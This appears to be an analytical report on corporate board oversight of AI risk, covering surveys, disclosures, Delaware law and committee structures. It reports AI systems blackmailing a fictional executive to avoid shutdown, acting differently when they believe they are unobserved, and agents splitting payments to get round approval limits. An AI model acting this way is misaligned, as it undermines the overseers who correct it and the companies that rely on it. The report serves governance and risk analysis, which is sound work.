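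The respondents probably worked for big companies. MSP Channel's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control* describes the previous survey in the series, of 600 CIOs, as covering large organisations. If the September survey also covered large organisations, we can learn little from it about "UK firms" in general, most of which are small and have no CIO.

The CIOs reported agents breaking policy, which is also a much broader category than "going rogue" suggests. An agent might break policy because an employee gave it the wrong permissions, because an attacker tricked it, because nobody had told it about the policy, or because it worked around a rule to reach its goal. Only the last looks like misalignment, and the survey results do not separate the four. Many of the CIOs might not have been able to separate them either, because only 49% in the UK said they could produce an audit trail showing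 what an agent had done. The News International also reports that 68% would need more than a day to detect a "malicious" AI, but "malicious" suggests intent, and an agent can break policy without any.

Other surveys that autumn counted different events, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Dataiku's 53%. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA about agents acting beyond what their owners intended. *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* (Kelly, 2026) covers figures from ServiceNow, which sells workflow software and AI agents. An agent that opens the wrong folder and does no damage, for example, has acted out of scope but would not count in Dataiku's survey.

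Dataiku has a commercial interest in both the creation of AI agents and their governance. Its *Global AI Confessions Report* describes the company's product as a platform that gives organisations control over AI while they create "analytics, models, and agents". The day after the "rogue agent" stories appeared, LeMagIT's *Agent Management* (2026) reported that Dataiku was preparing the general release of a separate product for governing AI. The survey results help make the case for that product. In the UK, 87% of CIOs cited agent "sprawl", the spread of agents faster than anyone can govern them, as a challenge. Dataiku's chief executive said that most companies' current systems could not help them decide whether an agent should keep running. He may well be right, and he also said that companies had been led to think AI could run without management, which the industry might not enjoy hearing,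 but his company was selling a product to address the problem he described.

The News International treats the gap between the UK and the average as a sign of a governance problem peculiar to Britain. Another Dataiku survey, reported in Decision Marketing's *UK data chiefs ‘most trusting and least cautious’ over AI*, suggests a slightly different explanation. It found that 43% of data leaders at large UK organisations had delayed or blocked an AI agent in the past year, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 58% in the US. Companies that let more agents through would have more opportunities for something to go wrong. However, the two surveys questioned different people, and neither shows that British companies have more problems per agent.

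A fair version of the headline would be "About half of a small group of UK CIOs, probably at large companies, say an AI agent has broken company policy with some effect on the business or customers." That is still a good reason for a board to ask about its own agents, but it isn't evidence of how often agents are misaligned.

### How "agentic misalignment" became "insider risk"

A claim can change in a single retelling. Dataiku reported in February 2026 that 85% of CIOs said gaps in traceability or explainability had "delayed or stopped" AI projects on their way into use. CIO Dive kept that wording, but MSP Channel, giving the UK figure of 84%, wrote that such gaps had "halted" projects. A two-week delay clearly fits Dataiku's wording but hardly counts as "halted". This matters because few surveys cover changes to deployments.

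Safety research usually goes through more retellings than that. In June 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, an AI agent with access to a fictional company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair, though the researchers had deliberately left the agent few other ways to protect itself or its goal. The highest rate was 96%, reached by two models in one version of the scenario. The researchers noted that the set-up was artificial and that they had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

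The technology site VentureBeat ran the headline "Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives". The number is correct, but the headline omits that the executives were fictional and that the researchers had built the scenario to make blackmail tempting. Someone who reads only the headline could take 96% as the chance that an AI office assistant will blackmail its boss. A sceptic could make the opposite mistake and dismiss the result because the test was artificial. When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude to judge whether it was in a test, it blackmailed far more often in runs where it concluded that the situation was real.

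The insider comparison comes from the study itself, which is subtitled *How LLMs Could Be Insider Threats*. Consultants probably picked it up because large companies already have staff and software for catching employees who steal data or abuse their access, so a warning about insiders can go to a team that has a budget to act on it. McKinsey's October 2025 playbook for technology leaders calls agents "digital insiders" that can do harm unintentionally, through poor alignment, or deliberately, if someone compromises them. The blackmailing agents in Anthropic's study fit neither description well, because nobody had compromised them and many weighed up the blackmail in their written reasoning before going ahead.

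The comparison also suggests the wrong response after an incident. A company can replace a dishonest employee with someone else, but if it replaces a misaligned agent with another copy of the same model, it will have the same problem again. Switching vendors may not help much, because models from every developer in the study misbehaved in at least some of the tests.

Still, some controls that companies use for human insiders may also work on agents. Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, ran ten models through the blackmail scenario and let them raise a concern, which guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The average blackmail rate fell from over a third to about one in a hundred. This was another simulation, so the result only justifies trying the idea in real systems.

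Anthropic's statement about real deployments is also dated. METR has since collected real incidents involving AI agents, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, during a test. The blackmail rates are still not a forecast, but an article from late 2026 that dismisses such behaviour as purely hypothetical is out of date.

Board guidance contains very little of this. PwC correctly warns that AI systems can "behave unpredictably", but it omits the useful part of the research, which is that harmful behaviour became common under certain conditions, including a threat to replace the agent and a conflict between its goal and the company's. A board that knew this could ask whether any of its agents work under similar pressure, as the payment agent did in a small way at the end of the month.

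### Checking a claim before using it

A director can check most articles, surveys and guides of this kind in a few minutes with five questions.

1. **Who paid?** Look for "on behalf of" or "commissioned by". CIO Dive tells readers in its second sentence that Harris Poll did its survey for a technology vendor. The name of a well-known pollster shows that someone competent collected the answers, but the client may still have chosen the questions.
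2. **Who was asked?** Find the respondents' jobs, countries and company sizes, and the number behind the particular percentage in the headline, which may be much smaller than the total.
3. **What was counted?** Find the wording of the question. If the article only uses words like "incident" or "rogue", the number could mean almost anything.
4. **What does the primary document say?** Follow the claim back to the original survey or study and read its limitations. This also catches misattributed figures, like the Deloitte finding credited to McKinsey.
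5. **What does the author sell?** Press releases usually end with an "About" paragraph that explains this, and guides often end with a list of partners to contact. Then consider what advice the author would lose money by giving.

Often the article doesn't answer the second or third question, and the sponsor hasn't published enough to answer it either. The number then shouldn't go into a board paper, but the director can still ask management whether one of the company's own AI agents has broken a company rule this quarter, and who has read the log.

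## Which AI risks executives and directors rank and disclose

Executives and directors usually name cybersecurity when survey firms ask which AI risks worry them most. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covers about 600 directors of US public companies, most of whom said their boards needed stronger AI skills. They could pick up to three AI risks that most concerned them "from a board oversight perspective". Of the 561 who answered, 69% picked cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, 44% picked significant investment without clear returns, and 35% picked overreliance on AI outputs that weakens human judgment.

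PwC's key findings and the web version, *Governing what's next* (2026), give only these three answers. Neither shows whether PwC offered directors loss of control as an option. If it did, at most about a third of them chose it, because a larger share would have put it in the top three.

The top answer also combines several risks, so directors worried about hackers and directors worried about a copyright suit would have ticked the same box. The Conference Board, a business think tank and membership organisation, separated some of these risks when it surveyed 130 executives, largely from US public companies. Asked about the AI risks most significant to their company, 58% cited cybersecurity and data breaches, 33% privacy and data protection, 28% operational and implementation risk, and 27% legal liability. Cybersecurity still came first, so it would probably have led PwC's survey even if the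 risks had been listed separately, though by a smaller margin.

"Cybersecurity" can mean criminals using AI to break into a company or criminals attacking the company's own AI. In a separate PwC survey, 3,934 business and technology leaders felt least ready for attacks on AI systems, according to *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026). The term might also cover an AI agent that misuses its own access. At the manufacturer whose payment agent split an invoice to get round an approval limit, the CISO treated the event as a possible intrusion, so a director who heard about it from the CISO would reasonably tick "cybersecurity".

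The insurance broker WTW, with the law firm Reed Smith, surveyed directors, officers and risk managers around the world for its *Global Directors’ and Officers’ Survey Report* (2026), which included new questions about the aspects of AI that boards prioritise. Ruiz (2026), in *Global Directors’ and Officers’ Survey Report 2026*, attributes AI's rise on board agendas to errors, fraud and weak governance. Barchart published WTW's announcement of the results as *Geopolitical and AI related risks among top concerns for directors and officers*. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when someone sues the people who run a company, so a survey about it would naturally bring up failures that lead to lawsuits.

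### Falling behind as a risk

Many directors see using too little AI, or paying for AI that doesn't work, as a large part of AI risk. Boards told the accounting firm BDO that keeping pace with AI and other emerging technologies was the most significant challenge they expected to face (Jaeger, 2026, *BDO 2026 Board Survey*). In a 2026 Gartner survey, 64% of board members said organisations should take greater technology risk to deliver shareholder value (Pogorelec, 2026, *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire*).

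These answers are compatible with PwC's, because a director can worry about data leaks and still want the company to adopt AI faster. But the answers also make a high ranking for AI an unreliable sign of caution. A board that puts AI near the top of its list may be about to tighten the limits on agents or to approve more of them.

### How high AI ranks among a company's other risks

*Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks*, by Beasley, Branson and Pagach, reports an autumn 2025 survey of 1,735 executives worldwide, conducted for NC State's ERM Initiative and AICPA-CIMA, an accountants' association. The survey asked executives how far their organisation viewed generative AI as a top risk. Generative AI was a top-ten risk for 23% and a top concern outside the top ten for another 23%. A further 30% had it in their risk register, the company-wide list of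 risks, but did not consider it a top risk, and 24% said it was not an important risk for them.

Concern was much higher where AI mattered more to the business. Among the 453 respondents who said generative AI was mostly or extensively affecting their business model, 44% put it in the top ten and 8% called it unimportant. By industry, 31% of financial, insurance and real estate organisations placed it in the top ten, compared with 15% of manufacturers. Heavy users may have seen more go wrong, or they may have more to lose. The survey can't separate these explanations, because respondents answered only once and weren't asked about incidents.

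It also did not ask which AI risks people had in mind, but the report's examples give some idea of which risks were meant. In one example, a company builds a new business on "digital agents that operate business flows", and the listed risks are inaccuracy, unclear regulation and intellectual property disputes. The list does not include the risk that an agent completes its task in a way the company had forbidden.

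Companies may also find it hard to say where AI ranks because they record it in several places. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 225 senior risk and assurance leaders, described by Pogorelec, 54% said their organisation had a separate entry for AI in its risk register and also mentioned AI within other entries. Another 23% tracked it solely as a separate risk, down from 36% a year earlier. Spreading AI across the register can help, since the head of finance is more likely to act on an entry about payments than on a general one about AI. But the payment agent could then appear under fraud controls, software failure and supplier management without making any of the three a top-ten risk.

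### Gartner and "rogue agentic AI"

The closest thing to misalignment in these rankings comes from Gartner's quarterly survey of risk managers, auditors and senior executives about emerging risks. "Rogue agentic AI" ranked fourth in the survey for the last quarter of 2025, according to Accounting Times. In the first quarter of 2026 it ranked fourth again, as "agentic AI". Gartner defines the risk as such systems acting in ways "not aligned with organizational policies, goals, ethical principles or legal requirements" (quoted in Marks (2026), *AI & Information Integrity Emerge as Top Enterprise Risks*).

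| Gartner survey | People surveyed | Top-ranked risk | Place of agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 367 | Low economic growth | Fourth |
| First quarter 2026 | 337 | Unreliable information | Fourth |
| Second quarter 2026 | 316 | AI discovery of software flaws | Among the other risks highlighted |
| Third quarter 2026 | 308 | AI discovery of software flaws | Outside the top five |

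Like the policy breaches in Dataiku's survey of CIOs, such acts need not involve misalignment. The definition lists operational disruption, compliance problems and reputational damage, which are all harms to the company. Still, a risk manager who had read the payment agent's log could classify the incident under this definition, whereas most of the other surveys have no category for it. In Gartner's (2026) announcement of the results for late 2025, research director Gamika Takkar said that human intervention becomes harder as agents become more autonomous and complex.

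Marks, a commentator on risk management, said agentic AI worried him because an agent that works as intended today may not do so next week. Yet he said only the other four items on Gartner's list should concern operating managers, top management and the board. He didn't explain why he left out agentic AI, and it may have been an oversight.

By the third quarter, agentic AI had dropped out of the top five risks, although four of the five were about AI. Pogorelec reports that the two new entries were "AI strategy miscalculation", meaning big decisions based on benefits that arrive late or never, and "AI-driven competitive displacement", meaning losing customers to rivals that use AI better. So in the same quarter, risk managers became concerned about investing in AI both too hastily and too slowly. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face that quarter, though some respondents may have answered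 before they knew much about it.

Agents may have fallen in Gartner's ranking for reasons other than risk managers worrying less about them. Gartner defines emerging risks as highly uncertain ones whose effects most organisations have not yet substantially felt, so an agent risk that most companies had already experienced would no longer qualify, however serious it was. The ranking also uses a composite score, so two new risks can push an older one down even if nobody has changed their mind about it. And each survey drew on about 300 people, not necessarily the same ones each time.

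Gartner's respondents saw a different list from PwC's and also have different jobs. Gartner surveyed risk managers, whose work includes looking for unfamiliar risks. PwC asked directors, who have to approve budgets, what concerned them as overseers. Given these roles, it is not surprising that wasted investment came second among directors while agents that ignore company policy appeared on the risk managers' list.

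### Danger to the company or danger to society

Executives name different AI risks when asked about the world than when asked about their own company. The Conference Board asked 130 executives about both. Cybersecurity led the risks to the company, but 75% also expected AI to cause large-scale disruption to employment and workforce structures within three years, and 41% said it would worsen inequality. Few companies would list national inequality in a risk register, even if all their executives worried about it.

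Corporate affairs staff, who handle a company's dealings with governments, the press and the public, have also become more concerned. Board Agenda's *AI and geopolitical uncertainty are top corporate fears* (2026) reports that the share who identified AI as a risk to global business rose from 19% in 2024 to 44% in 2026. Risk to global business is broader than risk to one company but narrower than risk to society, and respondents could have been thinking about job losses, regulation or a crash in technology shares.

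In June 2023, Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute polled 119 chief executives around one of its summits about a much more extreme risk, that AI could destroy humanity. CNN reported that 34% said this could happen in ten years and 8% said it could happen in five. The other 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried". Two weeks earlier, prominent AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so the idea was fresh in people's minds.

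None of the reported answers fit a chief executive who thought AI might destroy humanity in thirty years. In a separate question, 58% said that the potential for an AI catastrophe was not overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% thought that AI could never destroy humanity but that its potential for catastrophe was not overstated. Those views are consistent, because a catastrophe can kill a great many people without coming close to causing extinction. The overlap shows how much the headline figure of 42% depends on the wording.

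No later poll of chief executives seems to have repeated Yale's question, so it is unclear whether the figure would be higher or lower now. The 2023 figure is best read as what one group of executives thought in a particular month. It probably shows more concern than a list of company risks would have, but the poll did not cover whether any of the executives had cancelled a purchase or restricted a system as a result.

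A risk register mostly covers the next year or few years, because managers use it to decide what to spend money on. A chief executive who believes there is a real chance of an AI disaster in ten years can therefore honestly leave it out of this year's register.

### What companies name in their annual reports

Listed US companies have to report their risks publicly to investors. The Conference Board found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025.

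S&P 500 companies cite damage to their reputation more often than any other AI risk. In an analysis of their filings, published in October 2025, The Conference Board found that 38% of companies cited it, while 20% cited cybersecurity. The category is broad because almost any public AI failure can embarrass a company. It could include both a chatbot that insults customers and an agent that deceives its supervisor.

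*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) covered a much larger group, with more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. The lower figure makes sense because the sample included thousands of small companies and stopped a year earlier. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, and paid growing attention to cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limitations of AI. Many of the disclosures were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing in response.

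Their main findings do not include a separate figure for misalignment, loss of control or catastrophic harm. "Technical limitations" could include an agent that works around a rule, but it could equally mean a model that makes arithmetic errors. Measuring how often ordinary companies mention misalignment would require reading the passages as well as counting words, because a filing may use "alignment" in its business sense, as PwC's guide for boards does.

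Companies that develop AI began warning investors earlier. In its 2018 annual report, Microsoft said that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that datasets might be insufficient or biased. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned in early 2019 that products using AI "can raise new or exacerbate existing ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges". Both warnings are broad enough to cover misalignment, though neither mentions it. Developers' filings shouldn't count as evidence about companies that buy AI, because a flaw in a model can damage everything its developer sells.

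### Why a risk factor is weak evidence of concern

A company's lawyers have good reasons to include an AI risk factor even if no director has ever worried about AI. Shareholders may sue when the share price falls, claiming that the company hid the danger. In the US, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives a company some protection for its forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. A paragraph about AI takes little work to write, and leaving it out could prove expensive if shareholders sue.

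Companies also copy one another's disclosures. Lawyers drafting an annual report usually start with last year's text and compare it with the filings of similar companies. Once several competitors have added a paragraph about AI, leaving one out looks like a mistake. The increase from 12% to 83% in two years could come partly from a few law firms giving many clients the same advice. It probably also reflects real change, because many more companies were using AI in 2025 than in 2023. The Conference Board's Andrew Jones says companies have "moved quickly to recognize AI as a material risk" but are still working out who oversees it and how problems reach the people in charge.

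The legal protection has limits, so companies have some reason to keep the wording accurate. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Alphabet over filings that reported no material change in its risks after executives had learned of a privacy bug in Google+, its social network. A company may have a similar problem if it warns that its AI agents "could" exceed their permissions when it knows they already have. The consequences would also have to be large enough to matter to investors, which a single invoice of €46,000 would not be.

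Specific wording is therefore better evidence that a company has thought about an AI risk than the inclusion of a paragraph on it. Somebody has probably thought about the risk if the company names the system it depends on, describes an incident, or rewrites its warning after one. Even then, the filing is at most evidence that the company followed a procedure.

### Why a company may leave out a catastrophe

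A filing that omits catastrophic risk is equally hard to interpret. US securities rules call for companies to describe what makes investing in them risky, and discourage warnings that could apply to any company. An AI disaster that damaged the whole economy would also reduce the value of an investor's other shares, so a lawyer could reasonably leave it out of one company's filing.

Managers also have a financial reason to ignore the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose the manufacturer is worth €2 billion and faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a catastrophe that would destroy it. Its expected loss is €2 million a year, enough to justify a place on most risk registers. Suppose also that tighter limits on its own agents would cost €50,000 a year and reduce the chance of catastrophe by a millionth of its current level. The company would save an expected €2 a year. If the same catastrophe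 would cost the world €100 trillion, the world would save an expected €100,000 a year. The limits would be worth paying for from society's point of view but not from the company's, even if its managers fully accepted the danger. These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever one company bears the whole cost of a precaution and almost all the benefit goes to others.

This argument doesn't explain everything, because companies do list dangers they can't prevent. Geopolitical shocks to energy supplies came second in Gartner's third-quarter ranking. A manufacturer can't stop a war, but it can sign contracts with several suppliers or keep more fuel in reserve. Companies seem to list a risk when they can limit the damage, even if they can't prevent the cause. A company that makes pumps or runs hotels can make very few such preparations for a loss of human control over AI.

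Large cyberattacks, another form of catastrophic risk, are an exception. AI's ability to find software flaws topped Gartner's list for two quarters in a row. Gartner advises companies to fix flaws faster, check their vendors more carefully and reconsider how much risk they accept. Risk managers may not think of this as catastrophic risk, but some of the work they do to protect their own systems would also make a large attack less damaging. A survey that listed "catastrophic AI risk" and "cybersecurity" as separate options would not capture the overlap.

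Misalignment in a company's own agents is a different case, because the company bears much of the damage and can reduce it alone. The manufacturer can't make its vendor's model safer, but it can tighten its payment checks and have an independent reviewer read the agent's log. So if its risk register has no entry for an agent that works around its limits, that can't be because the problem is too big for one company.

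## Board oversight of AI: legal duties, committees, expertise and reporting

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts largely determine what directors owe shareholders when a risk such as AI causes a loss. Judges there look at whether directors honestly tried to stay informed, and rarely second-guess which risks the board took seriously. This test is probably easier to pass than many directors fear.

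### What a shareholder has to prove

The oversight duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health-care company. A shareholder can sue if the board made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or if it consciously ignored warnings. Either way, the shareholder has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, which goes beyond gross negligence and means they knew they were not doing their job.

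The best-known complaint to meet this standard concerned a listeria outbreak that killed three people and was linked to Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker. Strine (2019) set out the allegations for Delaware's Supreme Court in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew, but the board's 2014 minutes never mention listeria, though they record an executive telling directors that September that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board first discussed the problem in February 2015, two days after the company began recalling products.

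Blue Bell's directors answered that the company had safety manuals, paid for audits and underwent government inspections, and that management regularly briefed them on operations. The court said none of this amounted to a system for informing the board. The board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss the subject, and did not require managers to send it safety reports. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold almost nothing but ice cream, so the court let the case continue.

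Even this ruling gave the shareholder only the right to gather evidence. Strine repeats the 1996 court's view that such a claim is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Because the shareholder sues on the company's behalf, he must first show, with specific facts, that most of the directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. He has to find those facts in minutes and other company records before he can question anyone under oath. Most companies can also point to a committee or a regular report as evidence of oversight. Strine lists claims that courts dismissed for reasons like these, including one against a bank that paid $50 million in fines and one where managers had deliberately kept the problem from the audit committee.

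In July 2025, an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial, and the parties settled the next day. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, it was perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public-company director to go to trial.

Directors still take the duty seriously because losing a lawsuit could cost them their own money. Delaware companies usually have a charter clause that protects directors from paying damages for carelessness, but The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that the clause does not cover bad faith.

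In January 2023, a Delaware judge ruled for the first time that corporate officers, like directors, have oversight duties. The case concerned sexual harassment at McDonald's, and the judge let a claim against the company's head of human resources proceed. Five weeks later he dismissed the claims against the directors, Goodwin (2023) reports. In a more recent case, the court dismissed claims that a bankrupt company's directors had ignored warnings, but kept some against two officers because of their internal messages, according to Sidley (2026). It also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the board had failed to set up adequate reporting systems.

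Executives will usually see warnings about AI before the board does. A chief information officer who sees one in an AI agent's log and tells nobody may therefore face more legal risk than directors who never hear about it.

### Relying on officers and experts

Directors do not have to check everything themselves. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. Relying on an outside adviser is also protected if the company chose the adviser with care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within the adviser's expertise. So a director of the manufacturer may accept the head of finance's word that the payment agent's limits work, unless the director has a reason to doubt it. The statute refers to reports by a "person", so a director who relied on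 an answer from ChatGPT would probably have a weaker defence.

Matera (2026) argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that this protection has limits when AI does the monitoring. Many companies use AI to detect fraud, screen transactions or sort employees' complaints, so the software influences what reaches the board. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received, but they can still ignore signs that the software is failing, such as a sudden fall in alerts or a regulator's inquiry into something it should have caught. Matera thinks directors don't need to understand how a model works internally, but should know what role it plays and ask whether anyone checks it.

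### If the board had been warned

Boeing is the best recent example of a board hearing about a danger and the harm happening anyway. After crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed hundreds of people, the company rebuilt its safety reporting. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing plane at about 15,000 feet because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Shareholders sued, and 95 pages of their complaint list warnings from the board's own papers, including warnings about inexperienced staff, unfinished planes moving down the assembly line and years of poor manufacturing records.

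A Delaware judge dismissed the Boeing case in August 2026. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and colleagues) explains that she saw the reports as a sign that the system might be working. The directors' response to them was a business decision, which courts leave alone even if it turns out badly. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) adds that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

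According to Yim and colleagues, a warning has to meet four conditions before ignoring it can count as bad faith:

- It made the need to act so clear that doing nothing implies a conscious disregard of duty.
- The directors actually saw it.
- It pointed to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm.
- It went beyond the routine risks of running the business.

Suppose the manufacturer is a Delaware corporation and its board did hear about the split invoice. The directors read in a board paper that the agent had knowingly worked around its limit and that the finance department had added a rule to stop it. Six months later, the same model is running in the purchasing department. It splits a large order to avoid a review and commits the company to buying €40 million of steel it doesn't need.

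The directors would almost certainly not be liable. Although they saw the warning and the later failure was similar, a single incident that caused no loss, and that management said it had fixed, hardly made the need to act unmistakable. Buying too much steel is also an ordinary business risk. The claim would be even weaker if the minutes showed that a director had asked for a follow-up report.

The directors in this story would be in a worse position if the company depended on AI and the board had no system for hearing about it, as with a lender that lets AI approve every loan and never puts the subject on the board's agenda. They would also be in a worse position if the agent were breaking the law and they knowingly left it running because it saved money. Delaware law lets directors take large risks with the company's money, but it doesn't let them choose to break the law. In a 2025 case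 about Regions Bank, the court let a claim proceed because the board appeared to have spent a year and a half planning how to replace the revenue from an illegal practice before ending it.

An AI agent can deceive its supervisor or work around a limit without breaking any law. The oversight duty therefore gives a board a strong reason to receive reports on AI and record that it discussed them, but only a weak reason to restrict a misaligned agent.

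The requirement that directors actually saw the warning also gives them a reason to avoid reading warnings. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* argues that public warnings about an AI tool make a claim against the board more likely. System cards often contain such warnings, but a director who has never read a system card hasn't ignored what it says. The Boeing ruling weakens this incentive, because the board's extensive records of bad news helped to protect it. Yim and colleagues caution that the ruling seems narrower than other recent ones and that the door plug accident caused only minor injuries. A judge might be less forgiving if a board had fewer records and the accident killed many people.

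### Lawsuits about AI so far

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). A judge came close in 2024, when a shareholder alleged that a telecommunications company had failed to stop its parent from centralising customer data to train AI. He dismissed the complaint because the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to act would be futile (Law360, *Delaware Vice Chancellor Shareholder Does Not Show Presuit Demand Was Futile*, 2024).

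Shareholders have brought other cases in California's federal courts. In April 2026, one shareholder sued Adobe's chief executive and 13 other current and former officers and directors, alleging that they knowingly let the company train its language models on pirated books, which led to copyright suits against it (The D&O Diary, *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit*, 2026). Apple's directors and executives face a similar claim (Law360, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). A suit against Alphabet's board also concerns the use of people's voiceprints (Law360, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*).

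All of these suits concern the data that companies collected or used for training, and most accuse the company of breaking the law, an area where Delaware's rules give directors the least discretion. None is about an AI system that did something its owner hadn't intended. Little in the complaints applies to the agents used by a company that only buys AI.

### The UK and the EU

British law sets a stricter standard. Under the Companies Act 2006, a director must show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in the same role, so carelessness is enough for a breach, and a company cannot exempt its directors from liability for negligence. In practice, shareholders rarely succeed there either, because they need a court's permission to continue a claim on the company's behalf. In 2023, the High Court refused to let ClientEarth, an environmental charity with a few Shell shares,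 continue a claim over the directors' handling of climate risk. A shareholder who accused a board of neglecting catastrophic AI risk would probably face the same difficulty, since judges are reluctant to tell directors how to weigh a large and uncertain danger against the company's other concerns.

The EU's AI Act deals with knowledge more directly. Since February 2025, it has required companies that supply or use AI to do their best to ensure that staff, and others who operate AI for them, know enough about it. The requirement doesn't mention boards, and a non-executive director who never operates the company's AI may not be covered. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed removing this duty from companies and instead requiring governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. A company should check the Act's current text before telling directors that training is legally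 required.

### What investors ask for

Shareholders can also vote against directors or put proposals on the ballot. Many follow the recommendations of a proxy adviser, a firm that studies companies and advises investors how to vote. The two largest are ISS and Glass Lewis. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* reports that 65% of US investors surveyed by Glass Lewis wanted every company to disclose clearly how its board oversees AI. Her summary says that most investors favour formal oversight structures, but the figures for specific structures are just under half. 46% said that the board or a committee should be tasked with overseeing AI, and 49% wanted the task written into a charter or similar document.

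Few investors appear to have a firm rule about AI. In the 2025 survey, 67% judged AI issues case by case and 29% had no benchmark or voting policy. Glass Lewis itself may recommend votes against directors if poor AI oversight has caused material harm, according to State of AI's *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era*, an unsigned web article. Such a policy does little about poor oversight that has not yet caused harm.

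Shareholder proposals on AI have mostly been about subjects other than board oversight. Wenger counted nine in 2025 that dealt explicitly with companies' use of AI, the same number as in 2024. Those at Meta included proposals on deepfakes in child exploitation and on the use of data. Several had strong support from investors unconnected with the company, but their total support was much lower because Meta has a class of shares with extra votes. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) names data centres' energy use, cost and climate impact as a particular focus of AI proposals.

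Shareholders put less pressure on boards through votes in 2026. Henderson and Smith, in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, count about 300 shareholder proposals of all kinds that reached a vote at S&P 500 companies, 18% fewer than the year before. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped giving companies its view on whether they could leave a proposal off the ballot. Directors won 96% support on average, and the chairs of audit, risk and technology committees won 97%, so a director who neglects AI has little reason to fear being voted out for it.

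### Full board or committee

Since neither judges nor investors prescribe a structure, boards choose their own. Having the full board oversee AI makes sense if AI affects strategy, jobs and spending at once, because every director then hears the same discussion. But a board that meets for a few hours a quarter can't spend long on how an AI agent got around a limit. A committee has more time for detail and gives the company evidence of oversight to show a court, but the other directors may stop thinking about AI.

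Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), a survey of directors and top executives, found that 52% of respondents said their board dealt with management on AI as a full board, 27% said it divided the work among all its standing committees, 13% said it mainly used a single committee, and 8% were not sure. The defence company Lockheed Martin combines these approaches by keeping primary responsibility with the full board and giving parts of the subject to three committees.

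Boards that assign AI oversight to a committee usually choose the audit committee. It works with the internal auditors, and at 78% of the large companies that EY's Pat Niemann studied, it already oversaw cybersecurity. The payment agent would fit there because it defeated a financial control. But audit committees already have a lot to do, and Niemann found that companies that gave AI oversight to a different committee described that oversight in more detail and more often wrote it into a charter.

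A technology committee can recruit members who understand AI. According to Henderson and Smith, 17% of S&P 500 boards now have such a committee, up from 10% in 2018. But many of these committees also promote new technology, so the same directors might recommend an AI project and judge its risks. A risk committee avoids that conflict and can compare AI with the company's other risks, but its members may know less about how AI agents work. Some AI developers have committees devoted to AI safety, which would be excessive for most companies that only buy AI.

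### What the charter says

A committee's charter lists its tasks, and small differences in wording determine whether an incident falls within the committee's remit. Wenger quotes three companies' descriptions of their committees' work from their 2025 proxy statements. Meta's privacy and product compliance committee oversees "artificial intelligence development and implementation, and related risk exposures". "Implementation" is broad, but the phrase appears in a list of product compliance matters, so an AI agent in Meta's own finance department might not be covered.

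Citigroup's technology committee reviews trends in AI and the bank's policies, practices and standards for generative AI. A manager could send the committee a policy every year without mentioning that an AI agent had broken it. Lockheed Martin's audit committee talks with senior staff about the use of AI in finance, accounting and auditing. That would clearly include an AI agent that makes payments.

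None of the quoted passages gives a committee the job of hearing when an AI system has acted against its instructions. A board could add this duty to a charter in one sentence. A charter that names particular technologies goes out of date quickly, so it would be safer to name the event rather than the type of model, such as any AI system acting outside its permissions.

### Who reports, and how often

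When Protiviti asked which executives were accountable for the success of the company's AI programme, 63% of respondents named the chief executive, 41% the head of information or technology, and 35% the head of operations. If these executives also brief the board on AI, a committee can hear a second account from internal audit or the chief information security officer while those executives are out of the room.

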